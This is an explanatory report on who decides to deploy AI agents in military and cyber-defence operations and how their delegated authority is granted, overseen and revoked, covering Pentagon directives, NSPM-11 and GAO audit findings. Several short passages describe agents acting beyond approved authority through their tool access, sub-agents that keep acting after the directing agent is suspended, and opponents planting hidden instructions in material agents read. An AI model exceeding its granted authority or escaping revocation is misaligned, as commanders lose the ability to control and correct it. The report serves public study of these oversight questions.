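# Who decides to give AI agents a role in military and security operations, and how their authority is governed

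## What it means to adopt an AI agent and to give it authority

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps and takes actions through software tools, rather than only answering questions. From one instruction, it might search a database, compare the result with last week's records, change a network setting and file a report. Armed forces, security agencies and cyber-defence teams now use agents in adversarial settings, where an opponent adapts to, deceives or attacks the people and systems involved. Governments, soldiers, AI companies and scholars disagree about who may bring an agent into these operations, who may decide what it can do without asking for approval, and who is responsible for the result.

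### Agents in military use in 2026

The US Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) runs GenAI.mil, a platform for commercial AI models. According to the department's own figures from May, cited in Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026), more than 1.3 million people used the platform within five months of its launch and deployed hundreds of thousands of agents. In August the department added Grok and ChatGPT to the platform, which already offered Google's Gemini (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Many of the agents on the platform presumably do office work, but a defence intelligence official quoted in Washington Technology's *Agentic-AI tools aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) said that keeping track of how each one performs is a major challenge.

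On June 25 the department announced Agent Network, a set of agents for battle management (directing forces during an operation), decision support and targeting. The agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders within seconds. The department's Chief Digital and AI Office leads the project with the Pacific, Southern and European commands, and Palantir and Lumbra supply much of the technology. According to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the network "does not autonomously select or strike targets". Its first uses are military decision-making and predictive targeting, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management*, and officials want units to draw agents from it instead of each building their own.

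Agent Network extends Palantir's Maven Smart System, a digital map and mission-control platform. Every US combatant command was using Maven in March, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in May that US forces had used Maven in strikes on 13,000 targets in Iran over 38 days, a figure that Fudan University also gives. He was describing a tool that helps people sort information, and the figure does not show how much of the work any agent did. In September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new command to build autonomous systems and supply them across the forces, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*.

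### Four decisions

"The Army has adopted AI agents" can mean several things. Adoption is an organisation's choice to make agents part of its work at all. For example, Army Cyber Command, which runs and defends the Army's part of the Pentagon's network, set up Task Force Lexington in April 2026 to build agents for a handful of jobs, such as data engineer. Lawrence (2026) reported in *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* that by October the task force had mapped out an entire Cyber Protection Team made up of agents.

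Adopting an AI agent does not settle what it may do unsupervised. MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026) reports that, according to the command's head, Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, the unit considers for each task whether to "let it do that on its own" or have a human check. It goes through this process daily and weekly. Delegated authority is permission to make a class of decisions without asking each time. A grant is one specific act of delegation, with a scope, limits and an end date.

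Someone must then decide whether to use the agent in a particular operation, and someone must be able to revoke its authority, meaning withdraw the grant so that the agent stops acting on it. Suppose an intruder gets into a supply depot's network at two in the morning. A general decided months ago that the command would employ agents. A colonel has since allowed them to cut a suspect laptop off the network without asking, but never a server. The major who defends the depot switches the agent on for this intrusion. An hour later, a sergeant on watch sees it cutting off healthy laptops and suspends it. These are four separate decisions, and the sergeant's suspension does not reverse the general's decision to employ agents.

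Problems arise when one of these decisions is made unnoticed as part of another. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) gives an example in which an agent proposes two changes to a battle plan. One moves a maintenance unit between support areas. The other removes the unit that screens the main attack, one hour before the attack begins. Both are "unit reassignments", so a tester who sorts proposals by type and samples one of each could check the harmless change and pass the disastrous one without examining it. The paper argues that a system will exercise whatever authority its tools make possible, whether or not a commander approved it. A technician who connects an agent to the tasking software therefore gives it authority, perhaps without knowing it.

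An agent can start other agents, which makes its authority harder to revoke. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) lists among the risks for defence organisations a sub-agent that keeps acting after the system that directed it is lost. Suspending the agent on a sergeant's screen might therefore not stop the sub-agents it started.

### Authority, responsibility and accountability

Military rules depend on the distinction between authority, responsibility and accountability, though people use the words loosely. Authority is the right to decide and to direct others. Responsibility is the duty to make sure a task is done properly. Accountability is the obligation to answer to someone for how the task went.

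A captain who lets a sergeant choose a patrol's route has delegated authority over the route. The sergeant answers to the captain for the choice, and the captain still answers to the colonel for the patrol. Under the U.S. Army's command manual, *ADP 6-0* (2019), commanders remain "solely responsible and accountable" for what subordinates do with delegated authority, and must check on those subordinates. Under the Navy's rule, *The Commanding Officer* (2002) in the Code of Federal Regulations, a commanding officer's responsibility is absolute, and delegating authority does not relieve the officer of it.

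Commanders remain accountable for the authority they delegate because they choose whom to trust, with how much, and how closely to watch. If accountability passed down with authority, an officer could avoid blame by delegating the risky decisions, and a superior looking into a failure could question only the most junior person involved.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), a general framework for handing tasks to agents, treats the transfer of responsibility and accountability as part of delegation. The Australian and US defence ministries reject this when the delegate is a machine. According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, Australian policy requires a named Accountable Officer for each AI-enabled function and does not allow accountability to be transferred to a technology. The Pentagon said in a statement in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that responsibility for lawful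 use rests with the human operator and the chain of command, not the software.

Eubank said that Army Cyber Command treats each agent "just like a human operator", with basic permissions that widen as it learns. The comparison fits how authority is granted, but not how accountability works. A sergeant who misuses that authority can be questioned, demoted or court-martialled, but an agent cannot, so the accountability that a human subordinate would have carried falls on the people around the machine. It may not always be fair to hold any of them accountable, a problem that philosophers call the responsibility gap.

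### In, on and out of the loop

Three phrases describe a person's role while a system operates. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action. With a human on the loop, the system acts while a person watches and can intervene. With the human out of the loop, the system keeps operating after activation and nobody is in a position to intervene. The first two roughly match the Pentagon's categories of semi-autonomous and operator-supervised weapons, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026). The Pentagon's remaining category is the autonomous weapon system, which, once activated, can select and engage targets without further operator action.

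These labels describe how much autonomy people allow a machine, which may be much less than it is capable of. The drone maker Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, since the aircraft can fly the whole mission cycle itself. Yet the company's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must make the final call on each target, which puts a human in the loop. An order could change the drone's category overnight. Similarly, Eubank said in October that a human was in the loop for all the work done by Army Cyber Command's agents, and that the command plans to loosen the guardrails step by step.

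Agents built on language models make the label "in the loop" even less clear. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* (2026) argues that engineers could program older systems to stop for human input at fixed thresholds, whereas a language-model agent's own output determines when it asks. A person "in the loop" may therefore see only the cases the agent refers to them. Designers can still put a hard stop outside the model, such as requiring a person's code to release a weapon, but they have to choose to build it.

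Another distinction is between systems that advise and systems that act. A decision-support system only proposes, ranks or summarises. Navy regulations make an older version of this distinction for the harbour pilot, the local expert who comes aboard to guide a ship into port. The pilot is "merely an adviser to the commanding officer", except in the Panama Canal, where the pilot has control of the ship's movement. As the department describes it, Agent Network only advises, like a pilot outside the canal.

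An AI system that only gives advice can still influence decisions, much as a ship's captain who has never seen a harbour will nearly always do what the pilot suggests. Annett and Giordano (2026) argue in *Losing the Loop* that as AI systems take over filtering and ranking, officers drift from deciding to supervising, because the system has already narrowed what they see. They also expect people to question a tool less as it proves fast and consistent. Accepting a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt is usually called automation bias. The essay argues from general tendencies and reports no experiment, so it gives a reason for concern but does not show how large the problem is.

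In June 2026, Bloomberg News reported in a story on NDTV that Pentagon officials had approved a revision of US targeting doctrine in April without publishing it. The revision describes an expected shift from today's practice, in which a human initiates actions, to systems "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". Commanders stay responsible in both cases.

### What an opponent changes

Most workplaces have to guard against an agent's accidental mistakes. In an adversarial setting somebody is trying to cause them.

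Opponents have long used deception to mislead commanders, and it can mislead an AI agent too. The Army's command manual describes how German troops in the Argonne feigned a retreat in October 1918 to draw attacking American troops into prepared fire. It also describes Sicily in 1943, where scattered paratroopers attacked whatever was near them and the most exaggerated German reports put their number at ten times the true figure. Some German commanders counterattacked where there was no enemy. An agent that turned such reports into options would have passed on the same bad information faster and in a tidier form. An opponent can also target the software directly by planting false records or hidden instructions in material the agent will read.

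Time pressure leads militaries to give AI agents broader authority. One argument for autonomy in the revised doctrine is that the speed of future warfare, and opponents' own AI, "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, likewise argued that network defenders need AI because attackers will use it whatever rules others adopt. The pace of operations is already high. In a sworn declaration that Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* confirmed as authentic, Stanley said US forces had used AI to strike 2,000 targets in Iran within 96 hours. That averages about one every three minutes, but many teams worked in parallel, so the average does not show how long anyone had to judge a single strike.

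Keeping the limits of an agent's authority secret has a sound military purpose. An intruder who learned which warning sign makes the depot's agent cut off a laptop could fake that sign on every laptop and make the agent shut the depot down. But secrecy also hides those limits from people who might question the grant of authority. According to Fudan University, outside researchers and even some members of Congress struggle to get full technical details where classified networks are involved.

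Test results also become outdated. Testers check an agent against the tricks they know about, and opponents then try others. The agents change too, since Army Cyber Command retrains its agents and suppliers update their models. It is legally unsettled whether lawyers must review a decision-support system again each time its underlying model is updated, retrained or replaced, a question raised in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional journal. Annett and Giordano call for continuous validation and warn that the demand for speed tempts commanders to skip it.

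The Army's manual requires soldiers to depart from a plan that the enemy's actions have made obsolete, so long as they act within their commander's intent and report when they can. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) extends this style of command to robots: the commander sets the intent, keeps authority over the mission and delegates parts of its execution to AI-enabled systems. It is hard to decide how much latitude to give these systems, because an agent that may set its orders aside when something unforeseen happens gives an opponent a reason to stage such events, while one that may not will carry on with a plan the opponent has already spoiled.

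### Five views on who should decide

Some would leave these decisions to the chain of command, arguing that commanders already answer for what their forces do and already work under rules for approving weapons. Others hold that a person must judge each use of force, and many states and scholars in this group want a standard of meaningful human control, under which that person understands and directs the attack. Some suppliers claim a right to refuse certain uses. In early 2026, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, Anthropic rejected contract changes that removed its safeguards against fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Advocates of legislation and treaties reply that elected lawmakers and states acting together should set the outer limits, not generals or companies. Still others accept that agents will hold some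 authority, but want a named person to grant it in small, recorded portions and be able to revoke it at any time.

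## The view that the chain of command should decide

Supporters of this view think the armed forces already have a sound way to decide about AI agents. Voters choose a president, who appoints civilian officials with the Senate's consent. Those officials approve equipment and give orders, and commanders carry out the orders and answer for what happens. In their view, this system can approve, issue and withdraw AI agents as it does other equipment. The rules for weapons that can attack by themselves are the clearest example, because they specify who must give approval, when, and after what checks.

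### How the Pentagon approves an autonomous weapon

The main rule is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09. It replaced a 2012 version and bans no weapon outright. Designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The phrase is deliberately vague. According to Just Security, American diplomats explained in 2016 that the right level depends on the setting. For weapons that select their own targets, the directive also requires two rounds of approval by officials near the top of the department.

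If the Navy wants a drone that circles over a coast and attacks missile launchers it recognises on its own, three officials must approve it before formal development begins (for smaller programmes, after the preliminary design review). They are the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (the country's second-ranking military officer).

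They must verify seven points, all about designs and plans, since no finished drone exists yet. The design must let people exercise judgment over the use of force. The drone must finish each attack within the time and area its commander intended, and if it cannot, it must break off or ask an operator. Its way of choosing targets must allow for the risk to everything that is not a target, such as a crane lorry that looks like a launcher from above. Its safety features and its protection against tampering and hacking must keep failures rare and limit the damage from any that occur. The programme needs a plan to test the drone in realistic conditions, including whatever an enemy might do to fool it, and a plan to follow the department's ethical principles for AI. Lawyers must also have finished a preliminary review.

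The second round comes before fielding, when the drone enters operational use. The Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment replaces the research under secretary, and the other two officials sign again. By then, demonstrations must have shown that crews using the real controls, training and tactics can exercise judgment and follow the law of war. Tests must have measured how the drone performs against enemy countermeasures and shown that programmers can correct unwanted behaviour quickly. Crews must have controls they can understand and a clear way to switch functions off. The programme must also monitor for changes in the drone's surroundings, data or use that could cause failures, and the full legal review must be complete.

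Prototypes need the same approvals, because the directive counts any operational use as fielding. A later version needs both approvals again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from what the officials approved. For a weapon that runs on AI, this rule may matter more than the first approval, because someone has to judge whether each model update is a substantial change.

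The directive defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to an acceptable level while still achieving the mission. Nobody has to show that the weapon is perfect, or reduce risk as far as possible by never attacking anything.

Four classes of weapon skip the senior review:

- Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only the targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A homing missile that a pilot fires at a chosen ship is one.
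- Weapons that defend a staffed base, or a crewed ship, aircraft or vehicle, against attacks that are very fast or come in great numbers. An operator must be able to step in and stop them, and they may attack only equipment, such as incoming missiles and drones.
- Weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels, again under an operator's supervision and against equipment only.
- Weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, for example by jamming a drone's radio link.

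In each class, either a person has picked the target or the weapon can act only against equipment. The ordinary rules for buying weapons still apply, and officials should document why an exemption fits before formal development and again before fielding.

The first exemption does not cover a drone intended to work in both semi-autonomous and autonomous modes, which still needs the review. Regional commanders must also make sure that nobody uses or modifies a weapon outside the exempt classes without specific approval. Under the directive, a general who wanted to let a drone like Anduril's Altius choose its own targets would first need the signatures from Washington.

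In cases of urgent military need, any of the three under secretaries or the Vice Chairman may ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense, the department's second-ranking civilian, to waive the senior review. The waiver covers only that review, so the design standard and the services' separate duty to carry out legal reviews still apply. But the directive sets no time limit on a waiver and does not define urgent need, so in a war one appointee can waive both rounds of senior review.

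### What the directive leaves out

Directive 3000.09 does not apply to cyberspace capabilities, to unarmed vehicles and aircraft, or to systems that are not weapons. It therefore does not cover Army Cyber Command's agents or the imagined agent that cuts laptops off the depot's network. Authority for cyber operations comes from other rules. The directive also does not cover a drone that carries only cameras, no matter how autonomously it flies.

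The last exclusion matters most for AI agents. Suppose an agent goes through a week of drone video and radio intercepts and gives a targeting officer a ranked list of forty buildings. The officer approves thirty, and aircraft bomb them. The directive does not cover the agent because it is not a weapon. Even if it were considered part of a weapon system, it would fall into the first exempt class, because software that finds potential targets and points them out to an operator counts as semi-autonomous as long as the operator selects the targets. The bombs are also exempt because a person chose every building.

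The agent narrowed several thousand buildings down to the forty that the officer saw, but no under secretary has reviewed any part of this operation. The coastal drone goes through two rounds of review, though it might attack three launchers in its entire service.

Just Security noted in July that it was unclear how agents that propose courses of action fit into the Pentagon's categories. The directive regulates one weapon at a time, but much of the autonomy may soon lie in the network that connects weapons, sensors and planning software.

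The gap has a practical reason. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, published *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of how the department oversees its AI. Officials told the auditors that the department had reported 378 uses of AI as of February. They thought the true number was probably higher, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Three of the department's most senior people cannot study each of those twice. Defenders of the directive can add that when an agent only proposes actions, the decision stays with an officer who answers for it. But the directive does not require anyone to check whether that officer has enough time and information to disagree with the agent.

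### New orders in 2026

On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which replaced President Biden's memorandum on AI in national security. It is the fullest official statement of the chain-of-command view. It attributes trust in the armed forces to "an unbroken chain of command and accountability" that runs from the democratic process through civilian and military leaders to the people who carry out a mission. It defines the chain of command as a succession of individuals. Under that definition, an AI agent can carry out a decision but cannot be part of the chain of command.

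The memorandum required the Secretary of War to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year afterwards. The new version must ensure that the forces adopt AI systems deliberately and that those systems respect the chain of command. The deadline was September 3, but by early December there was no public sign of a new version, so the 2023 text is the latest public version. The department may have finished an update without publishing it.

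The memorandum adds limited accountability, for two reasons. First, its accountability clause makes commanders and agency heads responsible for preventing censorship, ideological bias and unlawful surveillance, and for protecting civil liberties, but does not mention mistaken attacks, which other rules cover. Second, as is common in presidential memoranda, it creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court. If a commander ignores the memorandum, only his superiors can respond. It also orders agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, but this mainly affects suppliers.

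In an unpublished targeting doctrine from April, Pentagon planners expect AI to start actions under human monitoring and to shorten the time between spotting a target and firing at it. According to the Bloomberg story on NDTV, the doctrine also warns that commanders "must exercise caution to avoid over-reliance on AI output without human oversight", and an appendix on past attempts to automate targeting says that automation does not replace human thinking.

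Doctrine covers how to fight but does not approve equipment. A weapon whose AI starts an attack while a person watches would be an operator-supervised autonomous weapon under Directive 3000.09. It would still need both rounds of approval or a waiver, unless one of the defensive exemptions applied.

The doctrine says that AI in targeting "poses serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but it does not supply them. The update to Directive 3000.09 would have been a natural place for them.

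The doctrine also has new material on reducing harm to civilians. The revision came weeks after the Pentagon announced an investigation into a strike that killed an estimated 120 children at a school in the Iranian city of Minab. The Joint Staff said the changes came from a process lasting several years, and it is unclear whether they reflect the war. Some targeting experts hope more AI would prevent such errors, for example by comparing each proposed target with public maps and flagging anything odd for a person to check. If they are right, keeping agents out of targeting would also lead to civilian deaths.

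### Faster approvals and more choice for commanders

Other orders in 2026 changed how quickly officials must decide, and at what level.

In late September, Hegseth issued a memo on weapons that stop drones, and on November 5 he reissued it in a corrected copy. According to the department's announcement, carried by The St. Kitts Nevis Observer, every obstacle to approval must have a named owner, a timeline and a route for escalation. If an office does not act within 30 days, the requester notifies the Secretary's office. An office that refuses must send its written reasons to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which coordinates the department's counter-drone work. Officials must treat delay as an operational risk. Hegseth told them to record each delay or denial as a "risk of inaction", Vincent reported in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (2026).

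The memo also shortens the reviews. Lawyers should generally finish their reviews within ten days of receiving what they need. The services may not repeat a safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. Officials should use interim or conditional approvals where tests show that the risk is low or manageable. The memo does not change the rules on when troops may use these weapons.

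The memo covers counter-drone equipment, with or without AI. Many of these weapons, such as jammers and guns that shoot down incoming drones under a soldier's supervision, would already be exempt from the senior review in Directive 3000.09. The main check on them is therefore the ordinary approvals that the memo speeds up.

The memo also reverses reviewers' incentives. A reviewer who blocked or delayed a request used to face few consequences, while the soldiers on an undefended base bore the risk. Now a reviewer who refuses must explain the decision to a task force whose job is to get counter-drone weapons into use. The department's announcement mentions no duty to explain an approval. An official who doubts a system but cannot prove the danger in 30 days therefore has a reason to approve it. That may be acceptable for a tested jammer that does little harm when it fails, but it would be less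 so for a targeting agent.

Project Agincourt, which Hegseth created on September 30, moves choices about autonomous systems closer to the front. Its leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, report directly to him. In a letter of October 19, they wrote that competitions, exercises and performance in combat will determine which systems the forces buy in large numbers. According to MeriTalk, regional commanders will get more freedom to choose autonomous systems that suit their needs, so that each command can "build its own mix". In the letter, West and Strasiser contrast the Pacific with Europe to explain why a uniform set of systems would not work.

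Regional commanders can choose among approved autonomous weapons, but Directive 3000.09 still requires them to use those weapons as officials approved them. They can choose equipment outside the directive, including agents that plan and propose, without senior review. The plan to use combat results to decide which systems to expand also fits poorly with the directive's requirement for realistic tests before operational use. West and Strasiser promise that nobody will declare systems "ready on paper", which is sensible as long as combat confirms test results and does not replace testing.

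Project Agincourt should produce a four-star Autonomous Warfare Command with its own buying powers by October 1, 2027. Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) reports that the department plans to send the president a nominee for commander by January 7, and describes a new command of this kind as needing authority from Congress. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports instead that the president may create the command under existing law and must notify Congress within 60 days, though the special buying powers may require legislation. The commander would need Senate confirmation either way.

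Support in Congress looked doubtful in early December, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*. West and Strasiser had already written on November 30 that if no legislation comes, the Secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". The chain of command can thus build a good part of the new organisation with powers it already holds.

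The Department of Homeland Security has given similar discretion to one official. Under its revised AI directive, the chief AI officer may waive any requirement, including the list of prohibited uses, according to MeriTalk. The officer must coordinate with other relevant officials, consider the circumstances and document the technical and operational reasons. Waivers may not violate law, regulation or government-wide policy. The directive covers the department's intelligence offices and national security systems.

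The department still prohibits its staff from relying solely on an AI output to arrest or search someone or to deny a benefit. Since the waiver power extends to prohibited uses, the chief AI officer could apparently lift even that rule wherever other law permits. Staff previously had to oversee any AI that affected safety or rights, or that the department used for significant or final decisions. Under the revision, they must oversee "high-impact" uses, where the output is a principal basis for a decision with legal or similarly significant effects.

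The Pentagon's waiver looks strict compared with Homeland Security's exception. A senior official must request the waiver for an urgent military reason, and a higher official must grant it. It removes a review but does not permit anything that a policy forbids. At Homeland Security, urgency is not a condition, and the officer who grants the exception also leads the department's work on AI.

### The case for leaving the decision to commanders

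The first argument for this view is about legitimacy. Soldiers use force in the name of a whole country, so supporters think only people who answer to its voters should decide how. Voters can remove a president, and senators can reject the officials who would sign for the coastal drone, but nobody elects a software company's board or the engineer who decides which requests a model refuses.

Two former officials accept much of this view, with conditions, in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Vinh Nguyen, the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, notes that the memorandum, NSPM-11, places accountability with the commanders and agency heads who already hold authority. But he wants Congress to set the limits, because the memorandum leaves open whose reading of "lawful" counts. Michael Horowitz, who used to run the Pentagon office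 that receives requests for review under Directive 3000.09, finds more continuity than change in the memorandum. He writes that experts from both parties have argued for years for human responsibility through the chain of command. But he thinks such a framework works only if the people enforcing it respect institutional checks, and he doubts that everyone will trust this White House to do so.

Secrecy further weakens the argument from legitimacy, because voters can judge only what they know about. Directive 3000.09 is public, but the newest public targeting doctrine dates from 2018, and NSPM-11 provides for a classified annex. There are military reasons to hide an agent's exact limits, but they hardly apply to a general statement of when AI may start an action, because an enemy could do little with it.

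Commanders also know local details that outsiders don't. The colonel in charge of the depot knows that a fuel convoy leaves at dawn and that one old laptop schedules it. A legislator who wrote a rule two years earlier could not have known that, and neither could the supplier's staff. West and Strasiser make the same point on a larger scale by contrasting the Pacific with Europe.

The colonel knows the convoy schedule, but she may not know how the agent fails, for example that it mistakes a certain routine update for an intrusion. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Military Times in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) that control over a military AI system requires "robustly understanding a system's operating boundaries" through development, testing and training. Soldiers will decide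 when to use these systems, he said, so they need to recognise when handing a decision to a machine is a mistake. Directive 3000.09 requires the services to train and certify operators of autonomous weapons, but the colonel's knowledge of the depot's agent depends on whatever guidance and training the department supplies.

If a company's filter, a list in a statute and a general's order all shaped what an agent did, the company, the legislators and the general can each blame the others when something goes wrong. Making the commander answer for everything avoids this and gives the commander a strong reason to check the agent before trusting it.

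In practice, responsibility is split among more people than the phrase "chain of command" suggests. Four officials would sign for the coastal drone across its two reviews, a service would certify its crew, and a regional commander would send it out. If it then sank a fishing boat because its designers had described a launcher badly, the commander would answer for sending it, but the error would lie in choices that others had approved long before. Don Bacon, a Republican congressman and retired Air Force general, told a hearing on the Pentagon's AI in May 2025 that the department has plenty of principals and "too little clarity in who is responsible for what".

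The argument that has influenced policy most in 2026 is about the harm delay can do. Hegseth said in a speech at SpaceX in January that in a military AI race the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". Drones have been flying over American bases without permission, some reportedly in coordinated swarms, and a base waiting for approval cannot stop them. A review board sees the harm done by a bad system it approved, but rarely the harm done by refusing a good one. A commander is responsible for both kinds of harm, and so is better placed than a reviewer to weigh them.

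This argument is persuasive for a jammer or a missile defence, where the targets are machines and hesitation can kill the defenders. It is less persuasive for an agent that picks buildings to strike, because haste there can harm people who had no part in the decision. GAO's auditors also dispute the assumption that oversight causes delay. The department created its policy on responsible AI partly to speed adoption, on the theory that troops will use a tool sooner if they have grounds to trust it. Daniels similarly says that responsible AI and AI that works in operations should count as the same thing. If so, cutting the reviews could slow adoption.

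### What Congress's auditors found

Leaving decisions to the chain of command means relying on the department to supervise itself. GAO's audit gives some evidence of how well it supervises its use of AI in general, including uses that Directive 3000.09 does not cover.

The standard was a May 2021 memo that set six tenets for responsible AI. The tenets stress oversight across the department, testing and real-time monitoring, among other things. Between June and August 2025 the auditors surveyed ten parts of the department, including the services, Special Operations Command and Cyber Command, and asked each about one AI project. The projects included automatic target recognition and AI agents.

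Four of the ten respondents said that no requirements for their project matched the tenets. Seven expected someone to continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, and three did not know whether anyone would. Six had identified risks in using the system in operations. The answers on structure were better, as nine of the ten had set up oversight bodies in their guidance or begun to, and seven had taken steps towards oversight activities.

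GAO cautioned that ten projects cannot represent 378 or more. Its survey recorded what officials reported and was not designed to show whether any system caused harm. Some of the projects were at an early stage, which might explain a missing requirement. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, said in KJZZ's NPR story, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, that the tenets are not rules. They come from a memo, which carries less weight than a department instruction.

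Even so, the officials' answers about monitoring are hard to reconcile with the chain-of-command view. That view depends on a commander who can tell when an agent is misbehaving and withdraw it, and a commander can't tell if no one monitors the agent's outputs. Directive 3000.09 requires a monitoring regime before the department fields an autonomous weapon. Projects outside the directive fall under the 2021 memo, and three of ten officials could not say whether monitoring would happen.

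A 2023 memo authorised ten responsible AI posts, including an ethicist, in the office that should help them. The Pentagon had filled three by February 2026. As of April, 29 of the 64 tasks in its 2022 plan for responsible AI remained unfinished. The council where the services discuss these problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, which its officials blamed on other work, including guidance on generative AI. Four parts of the department told GAO that collaboration would have eased difficulties they had during that period. According to Bot Mutiny's blog post *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), the Marine Corps reported that the department's responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems, and the Air Force reported that suppliers' models lacked transparency.

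Until August 2025 the Chief Digital and AI Officer, whose staff includes the responsible AI team, reported directly to the Deputy Secretary. The officer now works under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, who is responsible for developing new technology and also signs off on autonomous weapons before development. This gives the officer less independence as an overseer.

Supporters of the chain of command can accept all of this and reasonably reply that the remedy is to fill seven posts, since an understaffed office does not show that generals should lose the power to decide. But commanders and the department's own officials had these figures for months, and it took auditors who answer to Congress to publish them and press for a remedy. The chain of command may well be the right place for the decision, but it still needs someone outside it to check how it decides.

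GAO recommended that the department give the council a charter and address the staffing shortage. It also suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to carry out earlier recommendations on AI staffing and responsibilities. The department agreed to both recommendations by email, but its officials had told the auditors they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during the current reorganisation. In September three Democratic senators, Jack Reed, Mark Warner and Chris Coons, had written that they feared the push to adopt AI was moving faster than its governance. As of October 22 the department had carried out neither recommendation, and it did not answer when NPR asked when it would.

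## The view that a person must judge each use of force

Many campaigners, lawyers and philosophers, and some soldiers, think that a person must judge each attack on its own facts. Supporters of this rule usually call it meaningful human control. Better staffing and tougher audits would not satisfy critics of Directive 3000.09 who hold this view, because once the right officials had signed, the coastal drone could still pick out a launcher and destroy it with nobody looking. Horowitz (2025) pointed out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that US policy contains no such rule, although Pentagon officials and world leaders often cite one.

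### Where the demand came from

The phrase comes from *Killer Robots* (2013), a critique of British policy by Article 36, a small London campaign group. A minister had just promised Parliament that weapons would "always be under human control". But a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note described a drone that searches an area for a type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor, who orders the attack. According to the note, it would be "only a small technical step" to let the drone fire based on its own sensor data, and this would be legal if the system had properly assessed the rules of war.

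Article 36 concluded that a promise of "human control" ruled out almost nothing, because somebody always sets a weapon's mission and every weapon is therefore under human control in some sense. The group asked instead for meaningful control over individual attacks, with three requirements. The people who plan and launch an attack need adequate information about the area, the reason for suggesting each target, the aim of the mission and the weapon's likely effects. A person must start the attack by a positive act. Those who weigh the information and carry out the attack must answer for the outcome.

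Later in 2013 Christof Heyns, a UN human rights expert, told the Human Rights Council that people must "retain meaningful control over weapons of war", as IBTimes UK's *UK Stance on Autonomous Killer Robots is 'Meaningless' says Campaign Group* reported. The phrase soon entered the UN talks on autonomous weapons, often without the words "over individual attacks". In 2014 *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), warned that speakers might mean control over a weapon system, over its critical functions (such as selecting targets) or over each attack. A government could claim the loosest of these kinds of control over any well-tested weapon that can be switched off.

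### Why each attack

In a 2016 background paper for diplomats, Article 36 based the demand for human control on two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. The second is that a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer prompts them to, without understanding what they are doing, is not really in control.

The group Article 36 gives a legal reason for requiring human judgment of each attack. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to verify the target, choose suitable means and call the attack off if it turns out to be unlawful. They must also assess the military advantage in the circumstances at the time, so one assessment cannot cover a whole war. The group infers that a machine may not go from one attack to the next without a fresh human judgment.

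When a program fires at the heat pattern of a tank, the commander, not the program, applies the law by working out in advance what the program will do. This is true however accurate the program is, so the argument still holds as AI gets better, which is an advantage when the technology improves every few months.

This view is weak because "attack" is loosely defined. Article 36 accepts that one attack can involve several explosions and several targets, and the law sets no numerical limit on an attack's area or duration. If destroying every launcher on a coast over a month counts as one attack, a person would need to make only one judgment, at the start. The group fears that autonomous weapons will push commanders towards such broad definitions. Its rule of thumb for resisting this is that, in equally complex places, a weapon that operates over a larger area for longer is less predictable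 and so less under control.

Supporters also disagree about how much the standard adds to existing law. *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015) describes some who treat it as a design principle that helps armies follow that law, and others who think a weapon without meaningful control should be illegal even if it met every existing legal requirement.

### What the machine must respond to, and who must understand it

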